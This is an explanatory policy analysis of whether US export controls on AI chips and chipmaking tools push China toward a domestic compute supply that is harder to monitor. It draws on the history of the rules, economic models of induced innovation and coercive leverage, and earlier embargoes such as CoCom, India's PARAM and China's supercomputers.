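# Do compute export controls breed independent AI capability tracks beyond oversight?

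## What the compute controls are and what the worry about them says

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require the seller to get a government licence first. Since October 2022 the United States, joined on some items by the Netherlands and Japan, has used them to limit the computing power, or "compute", that China can obtain for artificial intelligence. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in chips. These compute controls restrict exports of AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them, and lately also the remote use of chips in third countries.

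American officials defend the controls as a way to slow China's military use of AI. Critics worry that refusing to sell to China pushes it to build its own supply of compute, which outsiders would find harder to monitor because no foreign company sells, services or counts it. A future agreement on dangerous AI might then be unable to cover that supply. This worry combines several claims, and the evidence for them ranges from substantial to very slight.

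### The hardware and the few firms that make it

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running a model. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most of the world's AI developers use. AMD is its main American rival, and the telecommunications company Huawei designs the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing.

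A fast processor is of little use while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Joining the stacks and the processor on a common base is a separate specialised step called advanced packaging. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that favours the controls, argues that China's chances of closing the gap depend on memory, packaging and the processor itself (the "logic chip"), and that the logic chip is the one where Congress can still act decisively.

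Factories print circuits onto a disc of silicon with light, a process called lithography, and a shorter wavelength gives finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and less than 1 percent of the energy reaches the silicon, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. A factory without EUV can still make fairly dense chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, which Harithas compares to laying several coarse stencils over one another. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached the "7-nanometre" generation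 this way in 2022. (Chip generations are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer, denser chip.) Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so each working chip costs more.

Because each stage has so few suppliers, a government with power over one stage can cut off a chosen buyer. The United States has this power even over foreign firms, because its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to foreign goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these. The concentration also matters for oversight, because as long as a handful of companies sell the world's AI chips, their order books give a close to complete count of those chips.

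### How the rules developed

The controls predate 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. In 2020 it also required foreign factories to get an American licence if they used American equipment to make chips for Huawei.

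On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued rules covering all of China. They restricted advanced AI chips and supercomputers, as well as supplies for any Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022), so licences would be rare exceptions. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

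The 2022 test for chips included the speed of the links between them, so Nvidia soon cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing performance per area of silicon. It also extended licensing to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to more kinds of chipmaking machines (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Nvidia then released the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, which suits it more to running models than to training them.

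On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software to the controls, and 140 names to the Entity List. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024) gives the aims of the controls as slowing China's development of advanced AI for war and impairing its development of an indigenous chip industry. Critics think the controls instead spur that industry's development, and if they are right, the controls fail at the second of these aims.

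In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (15 January 2025) to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through third countries. The United States and 18 close partners would have been able to buy chips without a licence. Most other countries would have faced caps on total computing power, with a separate route for approved data centres, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused licences. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

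Meanwhile, policy on chip sales to China changed direction twice. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). Washington reversed course in July, and by August it was issuing licences under a deal that gave the government 15 percent of the revenue (Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put case-by-case review into force on 13 January 2026 (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

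*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the main conditions on H200 sales to China. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, the seller must disclose who will use the chips remotely, and the chips must pass through a laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers estimate that these conditions cap sales at just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Beijing, however, has discouraged Chinese firms from buying them.

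The latest rule concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train a model there. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence for AI chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents, a small cluster by present standards. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to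 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep Chinese firms from getting round the limits on physical shipment.

### Chip controls and tool controls

Chip controls withhold finished chips, or access to them. Tool controls withhold the machines, software and parts that a factory needs to make chips. The two have opposite effects on a Chinese manufacturer. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gains revenue and experience from customers who would have preferred Nvidia. If ASML or an American toolmaker cannot sell to SMIC, Huawei's chips become harder to make, although some Chinese toolmaker gains a customer. A control's legal label does not always match its practical effect. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* counts the 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a chip-level control, but HBM sold separately is mainly useful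 to companies assembling AI chips, so in practice the limit holds back Chinese production.

A government can tighten its controls on chips while loosening those on chipmaking tools, or the reverse. Washington loosened its chip controls with the H200 rule in January 2026. In February, the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter limits on tools, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools*. In April, two senators and a congressman introduced a bill that would tighten those limits and bring Dutch and Japanese controls into line with them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). Someone could coherently favour selling chips to China while withholding tools, so a verdict on "the controls" as a whole tends to leave unclear which ones the speaker means.

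### The worry in five claims

An independent track is a state's ability to build and run frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) on chips, tools and software that no foreign supplier controls. For compute controls to breed such a track and put it beyond oversight, all of the following must hold:

1. The controls cause China to replace imported chips and tools with domestic ones that it would not otherwise have made, or not so soon.
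2. The domestic replacements are good enough and plentiful enough to matter.
3. Developers can build frontier models on them.
4. Outsiders can see less of this domestic compute than they could see of imported compute.
5. The lost visibility would have served some real form of oversight.

If claim 1 is false, China may well develop an independent track, but the controls will not be the cause. If claim 2 or 3 is false, the controls have delayed China. If only claim 4 or 5 is false, critics still have an argument about markets and technological leadership, but not one about oversight.

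On the weaker reading of claim 1 ("not so soon"), the harm is the number of years by which the controls sped up the domestic industry, which could be many or hardly any. A factory may also make a respectable chip but in numbers too small to equip one large data centre. A strong Chinese model does not by itself establish claim 3, because Chinese developers also buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them and rent them abroad; DeepSeek, for example, used H800s made by Nvidia.

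Claim 4 compares imported chips with domestic ones, and even imported chips can be hard to track. Sellers know their direct customers, and BIS justified some of its 2023 licence requirements by the "greater visibility" they would bring. But a Chinese buyer can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, as Tang and Tran point out, and smugglers don't publish records. On the domestic side, Harithas expects deliberate concealment. He imagines secrecy about factory capacity and yields (the share of chips that work), large clusters whose power use is hidden within that of an aluminium smelter, and major advances that Washington discovers one to two years late. This is a forecast written from the viewpoint of an imagined Chinese planner, and he gives no example of a hidden cluster.

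The fifth claim gets the least attention. Visibility helps oversight only if somebody can act on it, and American officials can inspect a buyer in China only when the Chinese government cooperates. Under a penalty that came with the 2022 package, if a host government has not allowed a check within 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on an Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. Officials would be unlikely to have written that penalty if the checks had been going smoothly, so oversight before the controls was probably thin. The oversight that China's domestic compute might escape is mostly of a kind that does not exist yet, such as verification under an AI agreement, where each side would need to know roughly how much compute the other holds.

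### Who holds which view

The best-known advocate of the view that controls backfire is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), he complains that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market. He has also called them "a failure". Nvidia loses sales to the controls, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, takes a similar view. It argues that Chinese firms resisted decades of pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips because foreign ones were better, but the prospect of a cut-off gave them their own reason to switch. Both arguments concern claims 1 and 2 and have little to do with oversight.

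Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations, who helped develop export control policy at the White House and the State Department, defends the controls. He told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the most powerful instruments the United States has in its technological competition with China. Defenders tend to attribute Chinese progress to gaps in the controls, and the Congressional Research Service describes several. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American tools. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, kept a trusted-buyer status until December 2024. A rise in Chinese output is consistent with both sides' views. Critics will see it as a reaction to the controls, while defenders will see it as a sign that the controls were too weak, and these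 interpretations call for opposite policies.

Harithas is among those who think the controls buy limited time. He considers Chinese breakthroughs in chipmaking inevitable, and he values the controls for holding China back while the United States builds. Unusually, he expects the controls to bind weakly at first, because China can assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips from modified Nvidia products, smuggled chips and its own. He expects them to bind harder towards 2030, if a single frontier model by then takes millions of chips. Tang and Tran worry that each new layer of monitoring gives China another motive to do without American chips, and so may shorten the period of interdependence that gives the controls their leverage. The "backfire" and "limited time" views differ partly in emphasis, since Shivakumar and his co-authors at CSIS accept that the controls did constrain China in the short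 run.

### The missing comparison

All of these positions depend on how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe. China was already trying to build up that industry before the controls. In 2014 its government adopted a national policy for a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and set up a state investment fund to help pay for it. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial programme, followed a year later. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put public funding for the effort at about $150 billion. Domestic producers were meant to supply 70 percent of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent.

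Defenders of the controls can say that Beijing planned to do without foreign chips long before anyone withheld them, so much of the substitution since 2022 would have happened anyway. Critics can answer that the plan was failing until the controls led buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers, which state funding had not achieved. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools held 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025.

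The critics' comparison of before and after is suggestive but not enough on its own. Demand for AI chips soared in the same years, Chinese toolmakers had had a decade to improve, and Beijing was issuing its own purchasing orders. 2022 is also not a clean starting point, because the measures against Huawei had already shown every Chinese firm what might come. The CSIS paper mentions a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but BIS announced the controls on 7 October, when more than three-quarters of the year had passed, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

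Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and had fallen to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before the controls, China was relying more and more on American machines to make its own chips. Without the controls, it would probably still have made many of its own chips, perhaps more and better ones than it makes now, but on equipment that foreign companies installed and serviced. Beijing's targets would have counted those chips as domestic, but their production would not have been an independent track, because the foreign toolmakers would have known what they had sold and could have withdrawn their engineers and spare parts. So claim 1 depends more on whether China would have made its own chipmaking tools than on whether it would have made chips.

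The answer also depends on whether the controls are compared with a world where the United States never imposed them, one where it withheld only tools, or one where it lifts them now. The H200 decision can be evidence only about lifting them, because Chinese firms that have been cut off once will plan for it to happen again.

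## What economic reasoning predicts when a technology is withheld

Nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls, but economists can reason about how any country responds when a foreign supplier withholds a technology it needs. This reasoning leads to two opposite predictions, because a shortage gives people a motive to invent a replacement but also takes away some of the resources they would use to invent it. Much of the disagreement over whether the controls caused or hastened China's domestic substitution is about which effect is larger.

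### Why denial encourages a substitute

John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed technical change*, distinguished two forces. The price effect draws research towards scarce inputs because they sell for more, while the market size effect draws it towards abundant inputs because inventions that work with them have more users. The price effect tends to be stronger when users cannot easily swap one input for another. AI developers who are short of chips cannot simply hire more engineers instead, so we should expect them to put considerable effort into software that gets more work out of each chip.

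A ban on foreign chips lets a Chinese chip designer sell more chips at higher prices. Buyers who would have turned down a slower domestic chip now either take it or pay a smuggler's premium for a foreign one. The designer earns revenue from those who buy its chips and learns from their complaints what to fix. The ban guarantees a market for as long as it lasts, which gives investors and engineers a reason to move into the business and the government a reason to add public money.

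Ansgar Baums, in Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), agrees with the CSIS paper on why Chinese firms began to buy Chinese chips. He adds that the state chip fund, which raised roughly $20 billion and received another $32 billion in 2019, had bred a lot of corruption, and that the controls led the Communist Party's leaders to crack down on it. But the investigations he mentions took place in the summer of 2022, before the October rules, so of the controls, only the earlier measures against Huawei and other companies could have prompted them.

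### What denial takes away

Withholding a technology can also slow research, because chipmakers learn from the foreign machines they run and from the engineers who install them. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) combines this loss and the extra motive to invent in one model of the world economy. In the model, a country's technology grows out of its own research and research done elsewhere, and the country absorbs more from the countries and industries it buys more from. The paper measures that link by comparing trade flows with patent citations, which record one inventor building on another's work. In its baseline estimate, 10 percent more trade leads to about 3 percent more citations.

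One economic model treats an export control as a tax on exports. In a simplified version with two identical countries, a 1 percent tax raises the target country's research by (θ + α)/4 percent and lowers its technology by ξ(1 − α)/4 percent. Here θ measures how sharply buyers respond to prices, α is the share of spending that goes to the controlled industry, and ξ, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra research improves technology. With the illustrative values θ = 5, α = 0.2 and ξ = 0.9, the target does 1.3 percent more research, but its technology is still 0.18 percent worse. Its technology worsens because the exporting country loses customers and cuts its own research by 1.7 percent, and the target had been learning from that research as well as from its own. If knowledge does not cross borders at all, the control improves the target's technology instead.

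Ma and colleagues also fitted a full version of their model to data from 2015 to 2019. In it, a 30 percent export tax on industries whose goods have both civilian and military uses lowers China's level of technology in computers and electronics, the category that includes chips, by 2.2 percent. Chinese research rises in several of the taxed industries but falls by 1.2 percent in computers and electronics, so the model does not support the critics in the industry they care about most. These figures probably deserve little weight for AI chips, because a ban can stop sales that would continue under a tax, and the exercise includes no Chinese subsidies in response. The model's dependence on knowledge flows is more useful, since it suggests that a control does more lasting damage when it cuts off know-how than when it cuts off finished goods.

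Withholding a technology could also keep a country behind. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technological leader and a laggard that may fight each other. Sharing technology raises their combined output, but it also leads both to arm more heavily. When the gap between them is wide and peace is insecure, the leader does better by refusing to share, and the laggard may remain in what the paper calls a "low-technology trap". However, the model rules out induced innovation, because it covers a single period in which the laggard can advance only by receiving the leader's technology. The trap is also less likely when the laggard is good at absorbing new methods. SMIC reached 7 nanometres on older machines, which suggests that China is good at this.

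### Why chip controls and tool controls differ

Export controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking tools limit their supply. A hypothetical example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose Chinese AI developers want 1 million chips a year and, when free to import, buy 800,000 abroad and 200,000 at home. Chinese factories could expand to meet any demand if they had foreign tools, but can make at most 300,000 chips a year without them. For simplicity, assume Chinese chips are as good as foreign ones.

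| American policy (invented numbers) | Chips made in China | Chips imported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and tools | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Withhold chips, sell tools | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sell chips, withhold tools | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Withhold chips and tools | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

If the United States withholds only chips, Chinese chipmakers get their whole home market and can still buy the tools to supply it. Withholding only tools has no effect at first, because Chinese factories have spare capacity, but it stops them from growing later. China's total compute falls only when the United States withholds both. Even then, Chinese factories make more chips than they would under free trade, although with a tighter limit, say 100,000, they would make fewer. So with both controls in force, the price of a Chinese chip should rise, but economic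 reasoning alone doesn't settle whether output rises or falls. Letting Nvidia sell the H200 while tightening the limits on tools, as some in Congress want, would move American policy towards the third row.

The limit of 300,000 will rise, because a tool control affects Chinese toolmakers much as a chip control affects Huawei. Baums quotes a Chinese technology blogger who says that SMIC and even Huawei used to pay little attention to small domestic suppliers of equipment and materials. Now those suppliers get the orders, and Baums expects Huawei to send its own engineers to help them improve. Tool controls therefore move induced innovation to an earlier stage of production, where success should take longer.

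How much longer is in dispute. Baums grants that ASML's lithography machines, which depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers, may be the hardest technology to replace, but he reports that ASML's executives regard technological leadership as short-lived. They know the technology very well, but they also have machines to sell in China, so their opinion needs the same caution as Nvidia's.

### When a state pays for a substitute

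A government has reason to build a substitute before any ban if the expected loss from a cut-off, meaning its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the substitute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss would be $300 billion and the substitute costs $100 billion. If officials put the probability at 0.1, the expected loss is $30 billion and they should keep importing. If something raises the probability to 0.6, the expected loss is $180 billion and they should build. The decision changes at a probability of one in three, even though the technology and its price have not changed.

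Private firms have less incentive than the state to guard against a cut-off. A firm that relies on foreign chips counts its own losses but ignores how its dependence weakens its government's position in a dispute. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, calls this a national security externality, because no market pays firms for adding to their country's bargaining power. If the firms in the example would bear only half of the loss, their expected loss is $90 billion even at a probability of 0.6, so they will not spend $100 billion to prevent it. The state has to cover at least the remaining $10 billion, so subsidies to chipmakers can make sense even when private investors would stay away.

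Suppose the foreign government lifts its ban after the state has spent $80 billion. The state can't recover that money, so it should compare the expected loss from another cut-off with the $20 billion still to pay. It should stop only if the probability of another cut-off is below about 0.07. It should therefore continue even if its estimate returns to the original 0.1, and officials who have lived through one ban are unlikely to lower their estimate that far.

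Firms can also keep using a substitute after a ban ends. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) starts from Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. In the model, one advanced supplier keeps its rivals out of the market, partly because a buyer would have to pay to adapt its production to their poorer materials. A ban forces the buyer to pay for that change. Once the ban ends, the buyer has no reason to return unless the old supplier offers a low enough price, and the government that imposed the ban may have permanently lost its power to threaten that buyer.

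But Park's buyers adapt only once, whereas part of the cost of replacing foreign AI chips recurs every year. Foreign chips keep improving, so a Chinese chipmaker has to keep spending just to avoid falling further behind. Even if the decision to build a chip industry is hard to reverse, Beijing could sensibly keep its chipmakers in business as insurance and still let AI developers buy from Nvidia.

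Defenders of the controls point out that Beijing planned to do without foreign chips well before 2022. Baums dates the first Chinese strategy papers on semiconductor dependence to 2009. In the example, if Beijing already put the probability of a cut-off at 0.4 in 2021, its expected loss was $120 billion and it would have built the substitute anyway. The controls could then have changed how fast Beijing built the substitute and how willingly Chinese firms bought it, but not whether Beijing built it.

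### Why using leverage wears it out

The analysis so far has taken the probability of a cut-off as given, but the foreign government chooses whether to cut, and its customers know this. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the choices of both sides, with international payment systems as its main example. Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. A dominant country, the "hegemon", then makes demands on foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse.

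The most the hegemon can extract from a firm is the difference between what the firm earns with access and what it earns without. If a bank earns 100 with access and 60 without, the hegemon can demand 40, and the bank is left with 60 whether it gives in or not. The bank's government anticipates this. It gains nothing by raising the 100, so it subsidises a domestic alternative to raise the 60. In the simplest version of the model, it also bans the foreign service. Every other government does the same, and the hegemon ends up with no power. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their more general model countries move in that direction without necessarily going that far.

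The hegemon can do better by credibly promising to take only a small share of the gains. Other governments will then tolerate some dependence, and the hegemon keeps its power but uses it sparingly. That power grows steeply as a country approaches complete control of an input, so the first losses of market share weaken the hegemon most. When its share falls from 95 to 85 percent, the supply outside its control triples, and a medium-sized country may then be able to resist its pressure. China would need more outside supply than a medium-sized country does, but a fairly modest Chinese chip industry could still remove much of Washington's bargaining power while leaving Chinese developers far short of the compute they want.

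In Becko and O'Connor's 2024 model, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, governments use peacetime trade and industrial policy to shape the leverage they will have in later conflicts. A government that plans this way has a reason to keep selling, so that its rival still depends on it when a serious dispute comes. Liu and colleagues add that a cut-off may erode this leverage by inducing innovation, which would give both sides more reason to separate. Their own study of a 2007 American rule found that the affected Chinese firms did more research.

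Together, these models imply that a government should use such controls rarely and save them for a dispute that matters. They also suggest that long public warnings are a mistake. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country that has lost access cannot build a financial system in the medium run, so it must build one beforehand. A threat without a ban gives the country a motive and the time to do so. Buyers can also stock up, and Baums reports a surge of Chinese imports of American technology before the 2022 controls took effect.

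This advice is seriously difficult to apply to compute controls, because the hegemon in the model threatens in order to get something, whereas the United States mostly wants China not to have the chips, much as Western governments wanted during the Cold War embargoes. China cannot obtain an EUV machine by making a concession. When a government's aim is denial, cutting off supply does not waste its leverage. The 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China, however, looks more like the payments in the model. The erosion matters more if Washington later hopes to offer chips in return for something else, such as inspections. The model also has only one hegemon, whereas China has leverage of its own and has threatened to restrict rare earths (IMF 2026).

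### Whether the delay comes at the right time

Defenders of the controls can accept that the leverage they provide will fade and still want to use it early. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A large but temporary lead matters most if there are a few decisive years in AI when the side with more compute can gain a lasting advantage or set the terms of an agreement. If China completed its own chip industry after those years, it would be too late to change the outcome.

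The usual reply is that nobody knows when the decisive period will come, or whether there will be one. Suppose the controls reduce China's compute until 2032, but afterwards China has more compute than it would have had without them, and that compute is less visible to outsiders. The controls help if the decisive years are 2027 to 2030 and do harm if they are 2035 to 2038. Even without knowing the timing, we can work out how likely an early decisive period must be for the controls to be worth imposing. If the possible gain and harm are equally large, the period must be more likely than not to come before 2032. If the harm would be twice the gain, that probability must exceed two in three. Anyone who expects AI to matter steadily over several decades should value an early delay much less.

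The early years help oversight only if governments negotiate an agreement while foreign sellers' records still cover most of China's AI chips. Otherwise, the delay may still serve American military aims, but it will not help verification.

The year 2032 is a made-up example, and theory cannot predict the actual date. That date depends on how much additional research the controls provoke, how much know-how China loses by no longer receiving foreign machines, and how long Chinese toolmakers need to match what ASML sells. Economic reasoning shows that some of these factors bring the date forward and others delay it, but not by how much. The effects could differ enough between chips and chipmaking tools that critics are right about controls on only one of them.

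## Earlier embargoes on computers, satellites and encryption

Earlier embargoes on advanced technology offer some evidence on questions that economic reasoning leaves open, such as how long a substitute takes to build, how well it works and whether outsiders can still follow the target's progress. The Soviet computer industry copied IBM for two decades and never caught up, while foreign programmers replaced American encryption software almost at once. China's supercomputers resemble the AI case most closely. After the United States refused to sell it processors, China built its own and disclosed nothing about its largest machines for years.

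### Soviet computers under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its lists covered computers, software, telecommunications and metalworking machinery. The Soviet Union had capable computer designers, but its factories made many incompatible models with little software. At the end of the 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964, so that Soviet users could run the programs already written for it.

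The first Soviet copies of IBM's computers appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM shipped the originals, and by then IBM was selling System/370. Some lag was unavoidable, since copying couldn't start until the original was on sale and then took years with poorer parts. Western specialists knew the design of these machines because it was IBM's, but they knew much less about Soviet military computers.

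It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work. Mountain thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but he was judging his own programme, and his estimate does not specify how much of the lead came from the controls. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

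The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, but the Soviet Union did not close the gap in between, according to Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*. They blame Soviet organisation. Planners bought finished products, and several thousand intelligence officers stole more, but Soviet industry lacked the trained people and management to build on what arrived. This is only a rough test of the controls' effect, because the most powerful computers still needed special permission in the relaxed years. Still, if Soviet industry made poor use even of the technology it obtained, its failure is weak evidence of how a country that absorbs technology well would fare.

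CoCom's history also helps compare controls on chips with controls on the tools that make them. The Bucy Report, written by a Pentagon task force in 1976, advised the government to control design and manufacturing know-how more than finished products. A later violation supports that advice. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines, which Soviet factories used to make much quieter submarine propellers. American analysts noticed the new propellers only in 1987.

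### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The US government feared the machine could also help design nuclear weapons, so it refused the model India had asked for and offered a weaker one for use only in forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. The centre unveiled its PARAM 8000 in 1991.

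PARAM's engineers linked 64 transputers, British chips designed to work in groups, instead of trying to match Cray's processor. The machine reached a peak of about a billion calculations a second, comparable to the Cray's, but programmers had to divide every problem among the 64 chips, and India's weather forecasters kept using the American machine. India publicised PARAM and exported several copies, so the project remained visible to other countries. But Washington lost the chance to attach conditions to its use, because an Indian laboratory needed no American permission to run a weapons calculation on it.

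The project succeeded quickly because India could still buy transputers despite the embargo. It had to design a way to connect the chips, but not the chips themselves or a factory to make them. Chinese AI developers have no comparable foreign chip that they can freely buy in bulk.

### Satellites and encryption

A third country can also supply the substitute. In March 1999 the United States began treating commercial communications satellites as munitions, after an inquiry into the help that American satellite makers had given Chinese rocket engineers. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European satellite containing them could not fly on a Chinese rocket without American permission. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched one for a Hong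 Kong operator in 2005 and another for a Chinese operator in 2007.

For their customers, these satellites were a full replacement, and they took about six years to reach orbit. But they were less independent of American suppliers than their maker, Thales Alenia Space, believed. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American supplier, admitted that it had wrongly classified some of its parts as free of the controls, and Thales gave up the product line. The next year Washington eased its rules for most buyers but kept the ban on China. American firms lost sales and American officials lost some leverage, but nobody lost much visibility, because radar can track any satellite of that size.

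Encryption was far easier to replace. It scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of guesses an eavesdropper may need. For much of the 1990s American companies could export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in eight days with about 120 borrowed computers. That year an Australian programmer, Eric Young, released free software with much stronger encryption, and its successor, OpenSSL, now protects a large part of the web. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of which used strong encryption. The US government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

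Strong encryption kept American eavesdroppers from reading messages, but exporting strong American software would have had the same effect. The controls may have preserved some visibility for a few years, because many foreigners used the weak export versions of American browsers. A control can therefore fail to stop a technology without causing the loss of visibility.

### China's supercomputers after the Intel refusal

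A supercomputer combines thousands of processors to work on one problem, such as simulating the weather or a nuclear explosion. Since 1993 a group of researchers has published the Top500, a ranking of the fastest machines. Owners enter voluntarily by running Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations, and submitting the speed. The usual unit is the petaflop, a million billion calculations a second, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflop. China's Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 to 2015, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

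China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built Tianhe-2 around Intel chips alone, so an American company knew how many processors it had sold for the world's fastest computer, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. NUDT planned to install Intel's next accelerator, a chip that handles the heaviest arithmetic, and to have the first machine with a peak above 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500. But in August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship the parts, then refused to grant one, according to an Intel statement reproduced by WikiChip. In February 2015 the department added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2015).

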